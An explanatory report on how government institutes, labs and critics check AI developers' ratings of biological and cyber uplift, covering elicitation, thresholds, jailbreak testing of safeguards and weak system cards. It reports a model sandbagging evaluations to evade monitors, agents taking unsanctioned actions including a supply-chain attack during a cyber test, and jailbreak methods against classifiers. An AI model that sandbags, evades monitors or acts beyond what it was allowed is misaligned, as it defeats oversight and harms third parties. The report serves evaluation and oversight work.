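# Outside checks on AI developers' claims about biological and cyber uplift

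## What developers claim about dangerous capabilities, and who checks the claims

Companies that build large AI models test each new one for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. They publish the results with the model in a document called a system card, along with a rating of how dangerous they judge the model to be. Under the company's own safety policy, that rating determines which safeguards are required. Government institutes, private laboratories and outside critics check the ratings. Companies raised several ratings in 2025 and 2026, but it is unclear whether the outside checks led to any of these changes or only confirmed what the companies had already decided.

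OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated the model "High" in cybersecurity but below "Critical", the top level of its policy. The company said Sol could find vulnerabilities and parts of an attack but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. Before Sol's public release, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested it on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network) where a model must carry out a 32-step attack. Sol finished the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

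The two findings are compatible. UK AISI concluded that Sol can attack small company networks with weak security if it already has a foothold and someone has told it to attack. It added that real networks are larger and more complex than its ranges. OpenAI's Critical level concerns hardened targets, so a test on a network without active defences cannot show whether Sol reaches that level. Sol never finished another range that had anti-virus software on every machine. OpenAI published the institute's results in the card alongside its own.

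### Uplift, test scores and risk

Developers and those who check their claims both want to know about uplift, which is how much more able a person is to achieve a harmful goal with an AI system than without it. If 10 in 100 beginners complete a laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 15 in 100 complete it when they also have the model, the uplift is five percentage points. This figure does not depend on how well the model does in an exam.

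Measured uplift depends on the baseline, and developers use different ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy behind its ratings, compares a model's help to novices in biology with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses the tools available in 2023 as its baseline. UK AISI compared Sol with GPT-5.5. A model can be much more helpful than a 2021 search engine even if it is only slightly more helpful than its predecessor.

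OpenAI gave Sol 350 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Sol scored 55.5%, compared with an expert baseline of 22.1%, the average score of 36 virologists on the same test. The test measures performance on set questions, so inferring uplift from the score requires a further premise. OpenAI hypothesises that practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting learned at the bench, is one of the main things holding novices back. If the main obstacle is instead getting hold of materials, the score is much weaker evidence of what a novice could do.

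Showing that a model poses a risk takes more evidence than showing that it has a dangerous ability. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, convenes an international group of evaluators to work on such distinctions. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, an inference about biological risk must specify the attacker, the setting in which the model is used and the path to harm, with evidence that the measured ability removes an obstacle on that path or makes the harm worse. Risk also depends on safeguards. Anthropic found Mythos Preview more capable than its earlier models but still judged the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", because it trusted its safeguards. An outside test that finds more ability than the developer reported therefore does not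 by itself show that the developer misjudged the risk.

### The levels that trigger safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The table closely follows the developers' wording.

| Level | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack |
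|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with a basic relevant technical background, so that they can create known threats | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities of practical use |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector"; or, connected to equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat with no human intervention | Finds flaws and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems with no human intervention; or devises and executes new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal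 |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Outside the scope of this level |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly helps threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", to do the same with weapons whose potential damage goes far beyond that of COVID-19 | Outside the scope of this level |

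The OpenAI wording dates from April 2025. The company restated the Critical cyber definition in August 2026, the month it began rewriting the policy, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A High rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before release. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, and the 2025 text commits the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

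OpenAI does not assign these ratings automatically from test scores. For each automated test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, often a level that strong human experts reach. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, weighs the scores with all the other evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. Sol passed the threshold on three of the four biology tests for High, though OpenAI noted that two of those three tests may no longer distinguish between strong models. OpenAI rated Sol High "precautionarily" and said that laboratory studies with human participants might still change the conclusion. Sol passed none of the three tests for Critical, all of which involve designing proteins or DNA. OpenAI therefore issued a below-threshold verdict for Critical, a statement that the model has not reached that level.

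Anthropic's earlier policy required it to decide, for each model and each kind of threat, whether the model needed the protections of a given "AI Safety Level" (ASL-3 is the level that comes up most often in discussions of biological weapons). Since version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, Anthropic has used "AI Safety Level" only for sets of protections and no longer for the thresholds. It must still address whether a model has crossed the CB-1 or CB-2 threshold, but its answers have become less definite. On CB-1, it wrote that it was hard to be confident, so outside testers have no firm conclusion to refute. It applied protections that it considers at least as strong as the old ASL-3 set.

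Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview falls short of the CB-2 threshold because it is weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and telling good hypotheses from bad. Anthropic concedes that, read very literally, the threshold's phrase "significant help" already describes Mythos Preview and many other models, since they make the relevant people more productive in general. It interprets the phrase to mean a major step change, like that from constant access to a world-leading expert, and expects to revise the text to say so. A critic who applies the current wording literally could therefore accept every test result and still disagree with Anthropic's conclusion.

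Anthropic's most consequential decision about Mythos Preview was to withhold it from general release, largely because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company said its scaling policy had not required it to do so.

Google DeepMind, the developer of the Gemini models, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. They mark the threats that it believes call for the strictest governance and mitigation, though it also describes applying safety measures before a model reaches a threshold (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

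### Why a low score is hard to read

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, using tools, prompts, repeated attempts and computing budget. A determined attacker would do this, so a tester who doesn't will underestimate the danger. OpenAI's policy calls for testing with the highest-capability settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Anthropic says it ran its automated tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview, including one not trained to decline harmful requests. It also rewrote prompts after studying the failures, and reported the highest score.

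Counting refusals as correct answers can lift a model's score above the expert baseline. On a 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge, where the expert baseline is 80%, GPT-5.4 scored 65%. Its score rose to 83.8% when OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as correct. The model's true ability lies somewhere between the two scores. Evaluators can narrow that range by testing a safeguards-off version, which has its filters disabled, its trained refusals removed, or both. SecureBio tested Sol with the biological content filters switched off and could also use a variant that OpenAI describes as "railfree".

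Computing effort also affects scores. NTI gives the example of a "reasoning effort" setting, where choosing "high" instead of "max" can change a score. Published results do not always include this setting. Some of OpenAI's tests vary the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, and the company now plots scores as a curve across effort levels.

A low score can mean a weak model or a weak test. According to NTI, poor performance helps to rule out an ability only if the test was sensitive to it and the tester adequately elicited the model's abilities. A newer complication is that a model may underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, could do badly in evaluations without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade the company's monitors. The set-up was deliberately adversarial, so the result does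 not show that Astra holds back unprompted.

OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A high score on one well-run outside test can therefore overturn a finding that the model is below a capability threshold, while repeated low scores only make that finding more believable.

### What outside checkers do

Some outsiders run new tests on the model. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do this for their governments. SecureBio runs biology tests, and Irregular, a security laboratory, runs cyber tests. These testers need access to the model, usually before release and often with safeguards off, and they can find abilities that the developer's tests missed. Their results can differ. Irregular gave Sol 197 challenges that required finding unknown flaws in current software and hardware. Sol solved 19,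 and Irregular rated it level with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. UK AISI saw a clearer advance, with completed attacks rising from 2 to 7. Both may be right, because ten attempts per model is a small sample and finding new flaws is a different skill from working through a network.

Some outside groups repeat or review the developer's own tests, which can expose mistakes in how the company ran or scored them. SecureBio came close to repeating one of OpenAI's tests of Sol. It measured a score of 53.5% on its Virology Capabilities Test, while OpenAI reported 55.5% on SecureBio's virology questions, though the two question sets may not be identical. Reviews from inside the company are more recent. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce began assessments on its premises in November 2026, under protocols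 that provide for discussions with employees. These assessments cover the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend), its safeguards and its monitoring, so they bear on uplift only indirectly.

Finally, independent researchers and commentators ask whether the published evidence supports the published conclusion. This requires no access and cannot reveal what a model is able to do, but it can show that an inference fails or that a threshold is in the wrong place. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the thresholds. It argues that the High cyber level is vaguely worded and depends on "automating" attacks, when AI might enormously strengthen human attackers well before it automates anything. It also calls the Critical level extremely high. If these criticisms are right, a company could apply its own definitions honestly, pass every outside test of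 its accuracy, and still warn of a danger too late.

### Why a danger rating goes up

An upward revision occurs when a developer gives its newest model a higher danger rating than its earlier ones, or when a later test raises the estimate for the same model. For example, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists, Critical, after rating GPT-5.6 Cyber High.

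A higher risk rating may mean that the new model is stronger, that the test has improved, or that the developer has become more cautious. The clearest evidence of a stronger model comes from running the same test on two models under the same conditions, as with Sol and GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones. Testers can see that a test has improved when the same model scores higher after they remove refusals, add tools or allow more computing. Anthropic acknowledged that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. A more cautious developer may act on doubts it would once have tolerated, so the rating can rise without any new measurement.

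Actual revisions reflect a mix of stronger models and greater caution. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. The model was stronger, as evaluations had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI was also being cautious, because it tightened its controls before it had established that Astra met the definition of Critical. It designated the model Critical on 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

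How much credit an outside check deserves for a rating depends on why the developer reached that rating. A developer's own tests will usually detect a large gain in a model's capabilities, and an outside test that finds the same gain adds confidence without changing the rating. Outsiders are more likely to change a rating when they bring a better test, or when their criticism makes the company less willing to accept uncertainty. In August, OpenAI cited its internal evaluations and unspecified "expert assessments" as the grounds for its rating of Astra. In the same announcement, the company said it was going to arrange testing by government agencies and AI safety organisations.

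## The view that outside testers supply evidence developers lack

Government institutes, independent evaluators and the developers who invite them to test models argue that outside testing produces evidence a company could not gather alone. A developer may lack specialist or secret knowledge of how attacks work. It has full access only to its own models, so it cannot run the same test on a rival's. It also wants to launch the product it is judging.

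### What outsiders bring

To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a tester needs to know how people build such weapons and where they usually fail. Governments hold much of that knowledge and keep it secret. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) says that describing in detail how a risk would unfold often requires highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might take them. The institute can get some of this information from colleagues elsewhere in government. It works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

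A clear example comes from nuclear weapons, though they fall outside biology and cyber. The US National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risks at a classification level that the company's staff could receive. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that flags worrying nuclear queries as users send them, and tested it on hundreds of invented prompts. The agency checked that the classifier had sorted them correctly. Although Anthropic had the engineers to build the classifier, it probably could not have written the list itself.

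Outside testers can also compare models across companies more thoroughly than a developer can. A developer can buy access to a rival's public product, but the rival's filters and refusals will block many of the questions that matter. An institute with agreements across the industry can test several companies' models with safeguards off, using the same questions and scoring. It can then tell whether a new model is more capable than other companies' models or only more capable than its developer's previous one.

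An institute that sells no models is independent in that it loses no revenue when it finds a danger and can choose for itself which risks to look for. Critics doubt how free a tester can be when the company controls its access to the models. UK AISI itself considers the science too young for a test to certify that a model is safe.

### When companies want an outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, has described how its member companies use outside assessors. Some assessors confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning. Those who repeat a test often find subtle problems, such as a biased scoring method or a model that reacts strongly to small changes in wording. Other assessors choose their own methods, which the Forum calls a test of robustness. Companies also supplement their own staff with hired outsiders,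 such as biosecurity specialists who help design an internal test.

The Forum suggests matching the depth of the assessment to the danger. If a model is far from any capability threshold, a check of the developer's own work may be enough, while a model near or above a threshold may need independent tests too. The Forum considers outside help especially valuable for highly specialised or classified subjects, where companies may lack the data or expertise. This is a sensible way to use scarce expert time, but the company that judges how close its model is to a threshold also decides how thorough the outside assessment should be. If it underestimates the model's capabilities at the start, it may choose the lighter check, which is less likely to reveal the error.

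### How a pre-deployment test runs

Before a government tests a company's models, the company voluntarily agrees to give it access, usually in a memorandum of understanding. UK AISI gives each company and each test a code name and restricts information to the staff who need it.

Time is short once a model arrives, so the institute's staff draft the report beforehand and write down the tasks, the scoring rules, the human baselines and the kind of claims they expect to make. This practice, known as preregistration, also makes it harder for testers to pick out the most striking result afterwards.

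The company then provides a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some stage of its development. UK AISI asks for the version intended for release and for a version with safeguards off that does not refuse requests. It also wants to switch filters on and off, train the model further on particular tasks, and talk regularly with the company's evaluators. The checkpoint may differ from the model the public gets. The institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model to gain time, but it considers it an open question how similar the proxy must be to the released model.

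Testing has up to three tiers. Automated tests come first and cover many areas within a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show a worrying gain over earlier models, staff spend another week or two trying by hand to draw out more of the model's abilities, devising new attacks and closely reading individual successes and failures. If the jump in ability is large, subject experts work for several more weeks, sometimes with a study of human participants. In 2024 the institute called this scheme its ideal and a work in progress. It did not yet know how reliably the quick tests predict the results of the slow ones, so a dangerous model could pass a quick test.

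The testers report privately to the company, before release if the schedule allows. The company can fix its safeguards, change its danger rating, delay the launch or do nothing. The institute may later publish its results, or the company may include them in the system card, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in many cases neither does.

Giving outsiders access to a powerful model carries its own risk. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. *Updates on AISI's work* includes an October follow-up on why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. A company may therefore hesitate to grant full access even if it has nothing to hide.

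### What developers changed after private reports

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the best-documented case. In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to stop two forthcoming products from helping with biological weapons. These were the model GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past the safeguards for many different harmful requests. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with the safeguards turned off, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also disabled the system that would have banned their accounts.

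The testers attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. In response to different reports, OpenAI changed the product, retrained its classifiers or corrected how it enforced its policies. One group of flaws allowed harmful material to pass in or out without triggering moderation. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

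CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent after its release. CAISI's experts first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This work concerned the security of a released product and had little to do with how much uplift the model gives.

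Anthropic described similar work in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that detect jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. They could get past an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a form the filters missed. Anthropic responded by restructuring its whole safeguard system rather than patching that one vulnerability. Anthropic says the testers found vulnerabilities both before and after release, but it does not say when they found this one.

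These cases are good evidence that developers act on private reports, but they concern safeguards, and neither company says that a tester's finding led it to rate a model as more dangerous. A tester who breaks a filter can show the company a working attack, and fixing the filter need not delay anything. If the tester instead thinks a model has crossed a capability threshold, they have to persuade the company that the model gives enough uplift, and the company may have to postpone a launch if it agrees.

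The companies are also the main source for these successes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) confirmed the collaboration in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, did so in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Both publications refer readers to the companies' posts for the findings. If a developer ignored a report, the public would be unlikely to learn of it from these sources.

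### Britain's programme and the value of comparison

UK AISI has evaluated frontier models since November 2023 and had begun testing them before release by February 2024. It and its American counterpart published pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. UK AISI expanded its work with Google DeepMind under a research memorandum in December 2025. In May 2026, it announced a collaboration with Microsoft to evaluate high-risk capabilities and test safeguards.

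By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools the results, which make the best case for outside testing because no single developer could have assembled them. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks. Two years later, the best model completed half. The institute also compared the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older system and more than seven hours for the newer one. A company could sincerely believe its safeguards were strong if it didn't know that a competitor's took about forty times as long to break.

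However, UK AISI did not name either system, and it says the report is not intended to compare specific models or developers. Customers, legislators and outside critics therefore do not know whose safeguards failed in 10 minutes, although the institute does.

The institute became more open in 2026. That spring it published separate evaluations of the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. In September it reported on the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks. With CAISI it also assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it behind the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Readers can use these reports to compare models across companies, which a developer's own system card rarely allows. The reports cover cyberattack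 and model behaviour, but the institute's list of posts for 2026 includes no similar report on the biological abilities of a single named model. For outside results on biology, readers have to rely mainly on what developers publish in their system cards and on private evaluators such as SecureBio.

Identical tests do not guarantee a fair comparison, because scores also depend on how much work testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. UK AISI raised one model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points after two weeks of work on the software around it. If testers did that work for one company's model and not another's, they could create a gap in scores that doesn't reflect the models' abilities. The Frontier Model Forum adds that assessors' results are hard to compare because they design their studies differently and have no common technical standards. That is a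 reason to have one institute test every company's models, provided it makes a similar effort with each.

### America's programme and its unpublished results

The American programme dates from 29 August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return.

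On 5 May 2026 the centre also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda. With agreements covering five large developers, CAISI could compare most of America's leading models.

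Very little of this work on American models is public. The US centre's joint reports with UK AISI on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are now two years old. The government has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in a story La Nación ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Congress had begun asking in August why the centre no longer released reports on how safely certain systems performed. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget.

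The centre no longer publishes its own findings on particular American models, but it still contributes to other public work. In October it helped to write federal guidance on AI agents that break their operators' rules during testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The same month its partner Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The roughly 30 models Scale tested were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

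Federal policy has also moved towards secrecy. An executive order of June 2026 told national security agencies to build a classified test of cyber capability. Participating developers are asked to give the government up to 30 days' access to any model that meets the classified threshold before they release it to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside can catch a mistake. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework on 3 August but disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according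 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Some of this secrecy is justified. Detailed questions about weapons could help an attacker, and models can learn a test that circulates widely, so Scale keeps the DualChem data away from them. Neither reason requires a tester to withhold every score, and UK AISI has published results without revealing its most dangerous tasks. Private results can still help a developer fix a flaw or a government prepare its defences. But someone who reads only the system card cannot tell whether CAISI agreed with the company's danger rating, objected and was overruled, or never tested the ability in question. It is also unclear whether CAISI's unpublished evaluations have led to any higher ratings.

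## The view that system cards do not support their own conclusions

Government institutes publish little of what they find, so most outsiders have to judge a developer's danger rating from its system card. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website about AI companies' safety practices, examined the cards of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in June 2025. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), he argues that the companies report strong results and reassuring verdicts but rarely explain how the results support the verdicts, so a reader can't tell why the companies thought the models weren't dangerous. He doesn't try to prove that the models were dangerous.

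### What a below-threshold verdict needs

A developer that concludes its model is below a danger threshold usually argues that a model with the dangerous ability would get at least a certain score on a test, and that its own model lacks the ability because it scored lower.

The argument works only if the test covers the threat, so that a model able to help with a real attack could not do badly on it, and the tester elicits the model's full ability. The developer also has to fix a cut-off before it sees the results, since otherwise it can place the cut-off just above the model's score. Finally, the score has to fall below the cut-off.

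A high score does not prove that a model provides uplift, because doing well on set questions is not the same as uplift. But a developer whose model scores highly can no longer cite a low score as evidence against uplift, and it needs to give another reason for its verdict.

### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 with the results of four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as nearly saturated, meaning that it would soon no longer distinguish between strong models. On the other three, according to Stein-Perlman, o3 matched human experts or substantially beat them. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which put o3 just below the High level.

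The tests are relevant if OpenAI is right about the importance of troubleshooting, and better elicitation could only have raised scores that were already high. But OpenAI did not publish an indicative threshold for any of o3's biology tests. If the threshold was expert performance, o3 reached it on three tests, and its results contradict OpenAI's conclusion. If the threshold was higher, OpenAI did not say how much higher, or why a novice would need an assistant better than an expert.

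OpenAI may instead have thought the tests were too easy for a high score to mean much. That is a reasonable position, but it means the tests did not support the verdict, and OpenAI must have based it on other grounds that it did not state. "On the cusp" may have been an honest best guess by well-informed people, but an outsider could not check it or tell what result would have put o3 over the threshold.

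### Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. It could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of uplift that required its ASL-3 protections, so it applied them. It judged that Sonnet 4 was still below the relevant thresholds and did not need them. Unlike OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic published cut-offs for many of its tests, but it mostly did not explain what the cut-offs meant or which tests its decisions were based on.

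Stein-Perlman calls two of the cut-offs absurd. One was for a set of questions about biological weapons, and the other was for a trial that measured how much the model helped people plan to acquire such a weapon. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), by two researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, points out a problem with the trial. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's cut-off for significant additional risk was an uplift of five times, which would require a score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could reach the cut-off.

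Anthropic did not publish the scoring rubric or the range of possible scores, so the figure may have a sensible explanation. It also gave a "raw uplift" cut-off of 0.8. Ho and Berg guess that this is the gain from using the model divided by the score with the model. On that formula, a score of 125% with the model and 25% without it gives exactly 0.8, so the two cut-offs would be equivalent. A perfect score with the model would give only 0.75, so every model would fall below the cut-off, however capable it was.

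Anthropic also stressed repeatedly that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. This does little to show that Sonnet 4 was below the capability threshold, because Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was above it, and a weaker model could be above it too. Anthropic had written of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, could no longer rule anything out. For the Claude 4 models, it reported scores below the test's threshold without mentioning that earlier judgement.

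Google DeepMind gave readers less information. It said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people past the key bottlenecks, and it published results from six multiple-choice tests, comparing them with the scores of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added the missing human scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison on the virology test favors the model because the experts had faced a harder answer format. Even so, it is hard to see how these six results could reassure anyone. Google DeepMind also tested the model with open-ended questions and may have based its conclusion on them, but it did not publish the findings.

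### The same problem in cybersecurity

OpenAI gave two reasons for judging its models to be below the threshold on cyberattacks. The models could not solve professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program to retrieve a hidden string, often enough, and they could not get through realistic simulated networks unless OpenAI gave them the solution code. But Stein-Perlman notes that Deep Research, an OpenAI product that carries out long research tasks, solved 70% of the professional challenges without internet access. OpenAI never stated what rate would have been enough.

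Anthropic reported that Opus 4 solved the one easy network challenge and one of the three medium ones, while Sonnet 3.7 had solved none of the four. For a harder set of three simulated networks, Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them. Anthropic named these network challenges as key indicators of catastrophic risk, so by leaving out Opus 4's scores on the harder set, it omitted the most important evidence.

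Google DeepMind's conclusion about cyber capabilities is better supported. The company did not publish its cut-offs, but its models' cyber scores were low enough that Stein-Perlman found the below-threshold verdict plausible. A missing cut-off matters less when a model does badly on a relevant test, because almost any reasonable cut-off would give the same answer.

### Scores that rose when someone tried harder

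Stein-Perlman also collected cases in which the developers' elicitation looks poor. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. The research organisation METR had measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. On these figures, the gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not explain why.

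Scores also depend on how many attempts a model is allowed. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then rescored the test to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. OpenAI and Anthropic were still allowing one attempt on such tasks. Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten, reasoning that a model that passes a task one time in ten could probably be improved to pass it far more often. A single attempt can also understate how useful a model is to a real user, who can often keep the attempt that worked. If each try is independent, a model with a 10% chance of success will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time.

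These examples concern AI research, so they bear on biology and cyber only by analogy. They show that published system cards contained large elicitation errors, and there's no obvious reason why the same teams would avoid them elsewhere. The errors may have been smaller in biology, because a model answering a multiple-choice question about virology has less to gain from better software than an agent that must write and run code for hours.

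One of Stein-Perlman's examples concerns cyberattack. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. He adds that Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber abilities. Meta's conclusion was therefore correct, but its reasoning could not support it and would have led Meta to the same conclusion about a dangerous model.

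He says he chose these cases because they were striking, and the cards disclosed too little for a systematic survey. The cases show that published scores can be far too low, but not how often that happens.

### What the common biology tests can show

Ho and Berg examined how much eight AI companies' biology tests could reveal even if the companies ran them well. They found no published biology results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models but gave almost no details. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

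Three question sets appeared most often. Ho and Berg consider SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test by far the most informative. LAB-Bench covers general biology research. One part of it requires the model to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy consists of what Ho and Berg consider quiz questions about hazardous science. Its makers designed it to help developers remove dangerous knowledge from models, not primarily to measure what a novice could do with one.

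By June 2025, models were scoring close to the maximum on the second and third sets, and only the virology test still left much room for higher scores. Ho and Berg think low scores on such tests would be good evidence that a model adds little risk, but models no longer get low scores. High scores are ambiguous because the tests leave out much of the real work of making a weapon. The tests could therefore no longer support a below-threshold verdict.

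Ho and Berg are more doubtful than Stein-Perlman about what strong test results imply. Stein-Perlman thinks o3's scores suggest that it did have dangerous abilities. Ho and Berg find no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but they conclude that nobody could rule it out. The difference matters little to this dispute, because on either view the published tests could not show that a model lacked dangerous abilities.

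### A standard for reporting the tests

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, including staff from METR and SecureBio, proposed a remedy in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a set of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological question sets in a system card. They had consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria cover six areas: the threat the test relates to, how its makers built and graded it, how testers elicited the model's abilities, the model's results, a human or other baseline, and how the developer interpreted the outcome. A reviewer gives one point for each criterion the card meets, half a point for each it partly meets and none otherwise.

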